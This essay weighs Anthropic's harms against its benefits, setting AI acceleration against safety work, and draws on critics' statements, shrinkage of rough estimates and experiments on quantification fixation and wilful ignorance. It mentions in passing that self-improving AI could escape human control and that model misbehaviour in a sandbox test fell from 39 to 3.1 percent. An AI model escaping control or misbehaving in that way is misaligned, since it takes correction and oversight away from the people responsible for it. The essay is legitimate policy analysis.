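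The essay skips Anthropic's technical safety work, which the critic thinks matters little or not at all. The critic sees no breakthrough in it big enough to justify speeding up AI, and also believes that nobody can control AGI well enough to stay safe. If that is right, the chance that any safety work suffices is close to zero. The safety benefit is then close to zero too, because it is calculated by multiplying by that chance. The near-zero estimate therefore comes from the critic's view of how hard alignment is. Readers who think alignment is hard but possible would have to estimate the benefits themselves.

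The critic admits that the analysis isn't balanced, but thinks the conclusion holds because the speed-up was too large for anything else to offset. That depends on how much risk each month of acceleration adds. At 0.5 percentage points a month, the top of the invented range used at the start, three years of acceleration would add 18 points. At 0.01, the bottom of the range, they would add only about a third of a point, which good safety work could plausibly offset. GPT-3 also came out in 2020, the year before Anthropic existed, so those three years of acceleration are a reason to question the founders' judgement but can't count as an effect of the company.

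The critic also makes different counterfactual assumptions about the speed-up and the safety work. In the critic's view, the founders caused the speed-up because no other company was ready to train language models on that scale. But they get little credit for training their models to behave, because any company that got there first would probably have done the same to satisfy customers and governments. Anthropic's founding bet rests on the opposite assumptions, that others would have built powerful AI anyway but wouldn't have done the safety work. Either pair could be true, but anyone who accepts one has mostly decided the verdict before reading any safety research.

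Another verdict that omits the benefits is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised and published it on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that it had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports two of the center's more specific charges, that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

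The signatories don't strictly need to count benefits, because calling Anthropic "not safe" measures it against a standard. A company can fail the standard and still lower the overall risk if the companies that would replace it are worse. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement accompanying the statement, likewise concerns the gap between the company's branding and its conduct.

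Nate Soares, who signed, judges Anthropic in much the same way. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life if you can do it more safely than the competition. He is confident only that anyone who does this must do everything in their power to change the circumstances, and he thinks Anthropic isn't behaving sensibly even by its leaders' own stated beliefs. He could be right about that whether Anthropic's net effect is good or bad.

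### Benefits without sizes

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) gives Anthropic much more credit. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter. Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its precedents for safety and transparency, and its efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks. In the letter, updated on December 1, Zarkesh also credits the company with recent sacrifices, such as letting in outside evaluators, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and delaying the next pretraining run. Zarkesh still finds the company's net impact hard to justify.

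Against the benefits, Zarkesh counts Anthropic's own advances and the pressure it puts on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has sped up China's AI development through distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. But Zarkesh is more concerned that Anthropic's hostile view of its competitors and of China has made it harder for companies and countries to cooperate.

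That possible harm is as hard to estimate as any of the benefits, because a lost agreement, like a prevented catastrophe, can't be observed. Suppose an agreement between the labs would have delayed AI by 12 months, and Anthropic's attitude made it 10 percentage points less likely. The expected loss would be 1.2 months, about as much as Christiano's highest estimate for ChatGPT, but there would be no dated event, like ChatGPT's release, from which to measure it.

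*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's approach "deeply flawed" but first offers six points in its defence. One is that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's, and another is that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A third is that the strategy might be optimal if the risk of misalignment is negligible. CA23 doesn't estimate how much risk any of the six removes.

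CA23, however, puts a number on one benefit that Anthropic hopes for. On CA23's reading, the company is racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and use up its lead on alignment research before going on to superintelligence, gambling on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. Because this safety benefit is measured in time, people can check it against release dates, as they do with acceleration. The small gaps between US frontier companies also suggest that the lead is short. If a month of delay is worth between 0.5 and 2.9 percentage points, as in the illustrative calculation for starting risks of 10 and 75 percent, a lead of under a month would be worth less.

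Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, would object that a month of that kind is worth far more than an ordinary one. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that even a few months with AI at about the human level could produce "millions of person-years" of work on alignment and other protections. The size of the benefit would then depend on the quality of that work, which release dates don't measure.

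The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also names benefits without giving their size, but reaches a favourable verdict. In 2025 he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, and published his reasons. He thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain good things, such as setting an example in how to evaluate danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He also thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He judges that these benefits outweigh the company's part in speeding up AI, intensifying the race and developing AI in risky ways, though he is "less sure" of this than he would like to be.

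Carlsmith supports this by imagining the present AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the one without it. This is the right comparison for judging net impact, and the signatories of the statement don't go as far. But it combines every benefit and harm into a single feeling, so a reader who disagrees can't tell which part to dispute. Carlsmith didn't base his decision on it, because he thinks a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall.

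### What a sacrifice measures

In October 2026 the safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, they included its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its team for designing its own chips, its heavy spending on automating AI research and its weaker safety policy. Amodei replied by listing things Anthropic had done in the past year that were good for safety and commercially costly, and wrote that they "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

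Amodei's examples include Anthropic's biology filters, delayed release of Mythos, clash with the US Department of War, refusal to sell to companies based in China, long public reports on its models, and gift of 5 percent in stock to a public benefit fund. He also cites its support for export controls and for SB 53, California's AI safety law. He concedes that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's nine items better, but says he is proud of its overall record.

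High costs are good evidence of sincerity. A company that only wanted to look safe would choose cheap gestures, so people who watch it give up real money can reasonably conclude that it cares. Economists call this a costly signal. But it reveals surprisingly little about how much risk the company removed. Suppose a company gives up C dollars for a safety measure, and would pay V dollars to lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the risk is its only reason for acting, it must believe that:

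risk removed ≥ C / V

If a company gives up $1 billion for a safety measure and values each percentage point of risk reduction at $10 billion, it must expect the measure to reduce risk by at least 0.1 points. If it values a point at $1 trillion, it need only expect a reduction of 0.001 points. So the more a company cares about safety, the less outsiders can infer from its sacrifices about what each one achieves. Even this minimum is only what the company believes, and the company could be wrong.

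Karnofsky wants Anthropic to develop protections that require so little sacrifice that other companies will adopt them, and says it can get "very big safety benefits" for a very small sacrifice. If he is right, a list of measures that required large sacrifices would leave out some of the best ones. The August update to the biology filters also made them less burdensome and, if Anthropic's tests are right, no less protective.

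The gift of stock may be the most expensive item on Amodei's list. If it amounts to 5 percent of the company, it is worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Hiscott and Hendrycks report for the public offering. How much it lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on what the fund pays for.

It is also hard to tell how much a company really gives up for a safety measure. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot for the items on the list, but thinks other legitimate considerations left it little choice in several cases. The signatories of the November statement believe that a reputation for safety attracts investors and staff, which would offset part of the loss. Amodei can't easily reject that, because his "race to the top" argument relies on responsible companies winning recruits and customers.

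Calvin's list has a similar weakness. Spending $500 billion on computing power shows how hard Anthropic intends to compete, but converting that spending into months of acceleration would require an estimate of what other companies would have done with the same chips.

### A score and some odds

One forum commenter estimated Anthropic's overall effect after another reader asked people to rate AI companies by their influence on the future per dollar spent. If an average AI company scores −100, the commenter's median guess for Anthropic was −75. The commenter thought Anthropic makes things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone. The commenter also saw a significant chance, though less than 50 percent, that Anthropic does the most harm of any AI company, because its safety work might give people a false sense of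 security and so prevent good regulation.

The 25-point advantage over other companies has to cover every benefit that nobody can count separately. Whether it is enough depends on where Anthropic's money would otherwise have gone. If a fraction f of it would have gone to average AI companies and the rest to something harmless, then:

effect per dollar = −75 + 100f

This is −75 if none of the money would have gone into AI and +25 if all of it would have, and it changes sign when f is 0.75. Someone could therefore accept the commenter's scores and still conclude that Anthropic does good. Another commenter in effect argued for a high f, saying that without Anthropic, Amazon would have invested its billions in an AI company that didn't care about alignment. On that view, Anthropic redirects some AI investment to alignment research.

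Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, similarly hoped to "displace money that doesn't care", but by 2023 he thought the strategy had failed (Semafor, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). He later wrote that a world where he had declined to invest in Anthropic doesn't seem obviously better, though a difference might still emerge. He thinks venture capitalists would have funded the company anyway. If so, his investment did little harm but also displaced little, because they could put their money into another AI company instead.

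Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, a benefit that can at least be counted in dollars. A fund he supports made grants of $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and he says about half of his giving doesn't appear in its public list. He also says startup shares are hard to turn into cash, so it is unclear how much of his giving Anthropic made possible. In his remark, he is judging one investor's decision, which is easier to judge than the company's existence.

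People have reported that Karnofsky puts a 49 percent chance on his actions making things worse. They are paraphrasing his 80,000 Hours interview, where he was talking about work on AI in general. He said that 60/40 odds of doing good might be reasonable for someone with a narrow aim. For impact on the scale that usually motivates people in AI safety, he thought the odds were "worse than 51/49" and would get closer to even as people learned of more considerations. This puts his estimate of the chance of doing harm slightly above 49 percent.

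Safety work with such odds can still be worth doing. A project that will either lower or raise the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, with 51/49 odds, lowers it by 0.02 points on average. A project that can change the risk by only 0.1 points needs 60/40 odds to do as well. But near-even odds mean that a careful range for the benefit of safety work should extend below zero, so a critic who sets the benefit at zero is not taking the most pessimistic position. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes one of Karnofsky's reasons, that even alignment research affects policy by showing how tractable the problem looks. If the research makes alignment look easier than it is, governments may do too little.

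### Do the verdicts follow speed or difficulty?

If people judged Anthropic mainly by how much it speeds up AI, critics should give larger estimates of acceleration than supporters do. If their verdicts depended mainly on how hard they think alignment is, the critics should be the ones who think it is hardest.

| | Verdict on Anthropic | Speed-up of AI | Alignment difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 essay | Harmful | At least a few years, from OpenAI's existence | Adequate control is out of reach |
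| Zarkesh | Hard to justify | Significant, no figure | Not central to the verdict |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Not safe | No figure | Signatories disagree |
| Carlsmith | Good in expectation, with doubts | Some, but outweighed | Nobody has an adequate plan |
| Karnofsky | Better in the race than out of it | Slight | About even odds of success if the world stays reckless |
| Amodei | Proud of the record | Some, no figure | Depends on how developers build AI |

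The critics do tend to describe a larger speed-up, but hardly anyone gives a figure for Anthropic itself. One exception is a commenter who suggested 3 to 5 months to Karnofsky in 2023. Karnofsky's "slight" describes what would happen if everyone who shares his concerns left AI companies, which is an even bigger question. The causation could also run the other way, if people who already approve of Anthropic are quicker to accept that somebody else would have done the same work.

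Mowshowitz thinks the verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the problems are. In his view, Anthropic is great if the problems are hard but its approaches can solve them, and things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond those approaches. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* describes a conversation that supports this. Its author, a critic of the company, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works there, agreed that an important crux was the chance that aligning superintelligence requires a pause of ten years or more. The critic put that chance at 15 percent and Hatfield-Dodds put it at about 5 percent.

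Ten percentage points may seem too small a difference to produce opposite verdicts, but it can be enough. Suppose Anthropic does an amount of harm h if the long pause is necessary, because it makes such a pause less likely, and an amount of good b if it isn't. With a probability p that the pause is necessary, the two cancel when:

h / b = (1 − p) / p

If p is the probability that Anthropic does harm rather than good, the odds that it does good are 19 to 1 when p is 5 percent and about 6 to 1 when p is 15 percent. If the harm would be ten times as large as the good, someone who puts p at 5 percent should support Anthropic and someone who puts it at 15 percent should oppose it. A ratio of ten is plausible if the harm is losing the only chance to prevent extinction and the good is a modest improvement in safety.

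But the difficulty of estimating the safety benefit doesn't explain several of the other verdicts. Carlsmith thinks the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and he believes he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic. He still thinks the company does more good than harm. Amodei's figure is also in double digits, although TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* describes him as more focused on the other 75 percent. He rejects the idea that the probability of disaster is fixed, because he thinks it depends heavily on developers' choices.

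The November statement fits neither explanation. Its signatories include Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says they disagree on almost everything but share a fear of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

Verdicts on Anthropic depend more on what people believe about its rivals than on either speed or difficulty. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else might do it anyway. A forum commenter gave the example of someone at Anthropic who might think the risk of doom is 15 percent if Anthropic builds AGI and 30 percent if another company does. Suppose Anthropic's existence gives it a one in four chance of getting there first, and each month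 of acceleration adds 0.5 points of risk. Anthropic then lowers the risk by 3.75 points, which offsets seven and a half months of acceleration. If the risk from another company is only 20 percent, Anthropic lowers the risk by 1.25 points, which offsets two and a half months. If Anthropic accelerated AI by 3 to 5 months, it would reduce risk overall in the first case and increase it in the second, so a somewhat better opinion of OpenAI and Google would reverse the verdict.

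### What Zarkesh saw inside the company

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an incentive to keep its opinion of its rivals low. The company selects for altruistic people, who believe it is more likely than its competitors to do good. This belief gives them an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead and makes compromises on safety easier to justify. If they trusted the competitors more, they would find it harder to defend Anthropic's speed on safety grounds. Zarkesh worries most about how this incentive affects the company's view of OpenAI and Sam Altman.

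Individuals face the same pressure. People whose identity depends on being altruistic find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and their bias is hard to notice when their colleagues are intelligent, well-meaning and biased in the same direction. Zarkesh, who had been proud of the work, was already questioning Anthropic's impact before leaving but recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only afterwards.

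As evidence, Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Both motivated reasoning and learning from experience would produce a sequence like this. Amodei told Calvin he had learned repeatedly that the race to the top works far better for a company at the frontier. Outsiders can't easily tell the two explanations apart, because each new position also suited the company commercially.

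The letter is one former employee's testimony, and people who leave a company are more likely than those who stay to have lost faith in it. Zarkesh then had hundreds of conversations over three months with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, who have their own biases. The letter is still useful evidence about what can change a verdict. Zarkesh writes that the possibility of having done harm became harder to dismiss as competitors began to share many of Anthropic's concerns.

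Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith warned that an AI company can be an echo chamber and that owning its stock can distort a person's judgement. He planned to keep in touch with people who disagreed and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. One person turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

Karnofsky said in July 2025 that too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He therefore rejected the idea that they all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, these companies would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He expected that if everyone who shares his concerns stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly but the world would be worse off.

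Some of the evidence since then favours Zarkesh. Several labs have publicly called for a slower pace, and OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs normally guard these figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would reciprocate. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", but acknowledges that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a pacing rule based on that measure. Rivals could also respond to Anthropic's pretraining delay. If one of them delayed a run of its own, that would count against Karnofsky's picture, although outsiders may not notice a delay of six weeks.

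## Whether the difference biases the verdict

Estimates of acceleration and of safety benefit both start from something people observed. They differ in how soon somebody has to make a judgement:

| Case | What people observed | First step that rests on judgement | Spread of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Release dates, and testimony that OpenAI considered launching in March 2023 | How much of a product's head start carries over to dangerous AI | 1 to 22 weeks |
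| AI speeding up Anthropic's research | Merged code and test scores | Whether the scores track progress towards dangerous AI | 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The length of the wait | How quickly AI speeds up AI research | 2 to 12 weeks, for different milestones |
| Alignment research | Misbehaviour in a sandbox test, down from 39 to 3.1 percent | Whether the score describes real use | 0.0006 to 0.27 points, for two hypothetical readers |
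| Misuse safeguards | Blocked test prompts, graded plans and patched flaws | How many people would seriously try | 27 to 21,000 expected deaths a year, from invented inputs |
| A month of delay | Nothing directly | How risky AI is, and how fast safety research lowers the risk | 0.04 to 16 points, at a starting risk of 50 percent |

In the first three rows, the highest estimate is at most 22 times the lowest. In the last three, it is at least 400 times the lowest, but those ranges come from hypothetical or assumed inputs, so they show only how far apart two people's estimates could be. The last row also affects the estimate of harm, which is firm only when expressed in weeks.

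### Uncertainty and bias

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero, however large they are. If both estimates are unbiased, then:

expected net effect = expected benefit − expected harm

Suppose the harm is almost certainly 1 percentage point, while the benefit could be anything from 0 to 3 points and averages 1.5. The expected net effect is a gain of 0.5 points, the same as if the benefit were certain to be 1.5. Someone who leaves out the benefit because it is too uncertain gets a loss of 1 point instead. This amounts to estimating the benefit at zero, which is correct only if the safety work is worth nothing on average. The 2025 essay on Anthropic's founders argued for an estimate near zero, but someone who leaves out the benefit for lack of data assumes it without an argument.

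Someone who keeps both terms can still bias the verdict by treating the middle of a lopsided range as its average. In the invented example at the start, the middle values were 0.24 points for the benefit and 0.16 for the harm. If the ranges for independent errors cover 95 percent of the possibilities and are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the averages are about 0.53 and 0.28, because a few very large values pull them up. The net gain is then 0.25 points instead of 0.08. Middle values understate the benefit more than the harm because the benefit's range is wider. But this correction depends on the extreme upper end of each range, where people have the least evidence.

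### How much to trust a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), a post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a good argument for discounting rough estimates, even unbiased ones. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews could easily be a fluke. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. By that formula, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

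Estimates of how much good a charity does don't come with a number of reviews. GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, ten years before he co-founded Anthropic, to work out the equivalent adjustment. If the prior and the error both follow a bell curve, the result is:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (raw estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The weight w ranges from near 1 for a precise estimate to near 0 for a very rough one. This adjustment is a form of shrinkage.

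Shrinkage can reverse a verdict. Suppose someone estimates that Anthropic does 1.0 point of harm, with an error of 0.5, and 1.5 points of good, with an error of 2. Before looking at the evidence, this person expected each effect to be around zero, with a spread of 1 point. The weight is then 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, for the harm and 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, for the benefit. The first row below has the raw estimates and the second has the adjusted ones:

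| Assumptions (all invented) | Harm | Benefit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1.0 | 1.5 | Gain of 0.5 |
| Both prior means 0, error of 0.5 for harm and 2 for benefit | 0.8 | 0.3 | Loss of 0.5 |
| Same errors, but a prior mean of 1 for the benefit | 0.8 | 1.1 | Gain of 0.3 |
| Both prior means 0, error of 2 for both | 0.2 | 0.3 | Gain of 0.1 |

The loss in the second row depends on assuming, before seeing any evidence, that safety work has no benefit. Someone who expected 1 point of benefit, perhaps because most of the company's alignment researchers are competent and well funded, would get a gain from the same data. The loss also depends on treating the harm estimate as precise. An error of only 0.5 is hard to defend, since the value of a month is a guess. The last row is therefore more realistic than the second, and its result is close to zero. A critic who shrinks the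 benefit heavily and the harm only slightly is using a sound method but underestimating the error in the harm.

Karnofsky acknowledges that choosing a prior requires a reference class, and that people can dispute the choice. Anthropic's safety work could be grouped with academic research programmes, safety departments in other industries, or companies' attempts to improve their competitors, and each class would suggest a different average.

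The spread of the prior matters too. In the comments on the GiveWell post, David Barry started from a published estimate that one kind of health programme saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this was better than 95 percent of such programmes. If the middle 95 percent of programmes differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ only by a factor of 10, the figure is about $260. So two people can agree on an estimate and on how exceptional it is, yet have priors in which the typical cost of saving a life differs by a factor of 17.

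The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but objected that a bell curve is the wrong prior for some questions. In Karnofsky's model, if an estimate of X has an error as large as X, its adjusted value is X / (X² + 1), measured in units of the prior's spread. A claimed benefit of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and a claimed benefit of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, so the bigger claim ends up with the lower value. If most safety projects do almost nothing and a few do an enormous amount, large benefits are more common than a bell curve allows, and the bigger claim should shrink less than it does in Karnofsky's model.

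Amodei also commented on the post. He read Karnofsky as saying that expected value is a fine goal, but that heuristics and intuition are often more reliable than explicit calculations, and he didn't think people should dismiss this as a technicality. His recent defence of Anthropic is consistent with that view, since it lists costly safety measures without estimating how much risk they removed.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses a further problem with choosing among rough estimates. The option with the highest estimate is probably overestimated, so whoever picks it should expect some disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have an error of 1. On average, the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85. With ten such options,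 the figure rises to about 1.5. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulated figures, but confirmed that the disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. Their remedy is again shrinkage, which they call "disciplined skepticism".

The curse affects people who compare several labs and charities and then join or fund the one whose safety work looks most valuable. It has less effect on someone who only asks whether the world is better off with Anthropic, because that person isn't choosing the best-looking option from a long list.

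### Using the same alignment difficulty on both sides

The shrinkage example treats the errors in harm and benefit as unrelated, but they partly come from the same belief about how hard alignment is. The table below uses invented values for easy, intermediate and hard scenarios, and in each one Anthropic speeds up AI by three months. The chances that the threat is real and that the work suffices are the earlier ones, with the optimist's used for the easy scenario, the middle person's for the intermediate one and the pessimist's for the hard one. The other three links in the benefit chain are 0.3 each. A month still has some value in the hard scenario because it gives extra time to negotiate a halt.

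| Percentage points | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per month | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Harm from three months | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Benefit from safety work | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Net effect | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.12 |

The overall effect is the sum of the three net effects, each weighted by the probability of its scenario. If the scenarios are equally likely, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel. With probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent, Anthropic lowers the risk by 0.02 points, and with 20, 20 and 60 percent it raises the risk by 0.05 points.

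Harm and benefit are both largest in the intermediate scenario, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the uncertainty about alignment. Across the scenarios, the benefit varies by 0.51 points and the harm by 0.42, but the net effect varies by only 0.21. Errors that affect only the harm or only the benefit don't cancel. If Anthropic sped up AI by four months instead of three, the net effect in the intermediate scenario would change from a gain of 0.09 to a loss of 0.06. If the chance that other labs adopt its work were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the gain would triple to 0.27. People who disagree about Anthropic might therefore make more progress by comparing their views on adoption and acceleration than by arguing about alignment.

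The cancellation works only if a person uses the same scenario for both effects. A supporter who takes the benefit from the intermediate scenario and the harm from the easy one calculates a gain of 0.54 − 0.03, or 0.51 points. A critic who takes the harm from the intermediate scenario and the benefit from the hard one calculates a loss of 0.45 − 0.03, or 0.42 points. Both results are more than three times the size of the net effect in any single scenario.

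Correlated errors can also change how much a net estimate should shrink. In the last row of the shrinkage table, harm and benefit both have an error of 2. If the correlation between those errors is 0.8, they partly cancel, and the error in the difference falls from 2.8 to about 1.3. The raw gain of 0.5 then shrinks to 0.28 instead of 0.1. But if the true effects are just as strongly correlated, the true difference between them tends to be smaller, and the gain again shrinks to 0.1.

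### Trade-offs with numbers on only one side

Few people work out a weighted sum before judging a company. Experiments on how people handle such trade-offs give some idea of which mistakes to expect.

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one, 1,000 people chose between a cheap hotel with a mediocre rating and an expensive one with a top rating. Half of them saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of dollar symbols, and the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Participants chose the expensive hotel 51.6 percent of the time when the ratings were numbers, and 33.0 percent when the prices were. The paper's term for this effect is "quantification fixation". The effect size, measured by h, was 0.38, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5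 medium. It ranged from about 0.25 to 0.60 in the other experiments the paper describes.

Another experiment matches verdicts on AI labs more closely because it also tests what happens when both sides or neither side have numbers. Two thousand people chose which of two engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance, and the other was more likely to stay at the company. When both likelihoods were percentages, 27.9 percent of participants chose the engineer who was more likely to advance. When both were phrases such as "highly likely", 32.7 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance. When only the likelihood of advancing was a percentage, the share rose to 44.2 percent, and when only the likelihood of staying was, it fell to 21.8 percent. The researchers had told everyone which percentage each phrase stood for, so the shifts weren't just due to confusion about what the phrases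 meant.

The effect persisted when people had money at stake. In a third experiment, people hired a worker and earned a bonus that depended on how well the worker did in a quiz. A candidate's maths score predicted quiz results better than their score in a game about angles. People who saw the angles score as a number and the maths score as a bar chart relied too much on the angles score and earned 6 percent less. Chang and colleagues also found that people who feel comfortable with numbers are more susceptible, so people who read AI forecasts may be especially prone to the effect.

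Quantification fixation favours whichever side has the numbers. If a critic describes acceleration in months and safety work in words, it should push readers against Anthropic. But Anthropic also publishes many numbers about safety. When someone reads that misbehaviour fell from 39 to 3.1 percent, and that the company "somewhat" intensifies competition, the bias should work in Anthropic's favour, even though neither percentage measures risk.

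In these experiments, the words and the numbers described the same thing equally well, so any change in people's choices was a mistake. But Anthropic's safety benefit has no number because nobody knows how large it is. Shrinkage justifies discounting a benefit that uncertain, so only the discount people apply beyond that is bias.

### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

People may give little weight to even a precise number if they have nothing to compare it with. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary tended to offer more, because students could tell that a torn cover was bad but not whether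 20,000 entries was a lot. This second difference was weak by itself (p about 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was highly significant (t = 4.56).

In another study, 112 students set salaries for programmers. One candidate had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar computer language, and the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. The students rated their understanding of how good the grades were at 3.7 out of 4, against 2.1 for the number of programs. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered more (t = 5.50). Students who saw both leaned towards the more experienced one, but again only weakly. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed a large number of studies that found such reversals.

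A sandbox score of 3.1 percent, like the 20,000 dictionary entries, is hard to judge on its own. Someone who reads only about Anthropic can easily understand that it competes with OpenAI, but can't tell whether 3.1 percent is good. Seeing several labs' scores side by side would help that reader give the score some weight. It wouldn't tell them how much risk the score represents, so they might go from ignoring it to relying on it too much.

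### Do people reward prevention?

Outside the laboratory, the public may undervalue harm that never happened. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* by comparing federal spending on natural disasters with votes for the president's party in about 3,100 US counties from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although they estimated that each dollar saved about $15 in future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

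One proposed explanation is that voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations. A safety lab is hard to credit for the same reason. But voters may simply have rewarded whoever sent them money, which fits the data at least as well. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, as with payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief for whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, won none, even though people could see the results.

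*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) also challenges the idea that the public doesn't value prevention. The researchers surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Prevention remained more popular than relief after people read arguments for both. Ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures.

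The two studies are compatible if people value prevention but rarely hear about it, as Gilens and colleagues suggest. In that case, the public might give Anthropic credit for safety work once somebody explained it. But supporting prevention in general is much easier than deciding whether a particular measure prevented anything. Most people understand how a levee stops a flood, and the survey didn't ask anyone to estimate the probability that one would work.

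### When people gain from the answer

The evidence so far mostly suggests ways to undervalue safety work. People with money or a career at stake may make the opposite mistake.

In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment in which one participant, the decider, chose how much money two people would get. Option A paid the decider $6 and option B paid $5. When deciders knew that the other person would get $1 under A and $5 under B, only 26 percent chose A. In a second version, deciders didn't know which option was better for the other person but could find out for free by clicking a button. Many didn't click, and when A was worse for the other person, 63 percent of deciders chose it. The difference between the two versions has an effect size h of about 0.76, twice as large as in the hotel experiment. The researchers called the excuse that ignorance provides "moral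 wiggle room".

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replicated the result with 54 students, half of whom made the decisions. They suspected that people had avoided clicking because it took effort, so they made looking and not looking equally easy. They also arranged the payments so that the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share of selfish choices still rose from 22 to 78 percent, although the groups were very small.

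*Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports larger numbers. Across 14 studies, 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 percent, chose not to learn how their decision would affect somebody else, close to the original figure of 44 percent. The rate in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 percent, and some related experiments, including some on donations and some with Norwegian participants, found no effect. Some people may have been inattentive rather than selfish. In one experiment, people often stayed ignorant when they had to act to get the information, less often when they had to choose whether to get it, and rarely when they received it unless they refused.

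Risk is another excuse, and it is closer to the problem of soft estimates. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, asked participants to value risky payments to themselves and risky payments to a charity. Participants treated the two kinds of risk very similarly when they didn't have to trade one against the other. When they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they became more averse to the charity's risk and less averse to their own. Exley points out that both changes made it easier to choose money for themselves.

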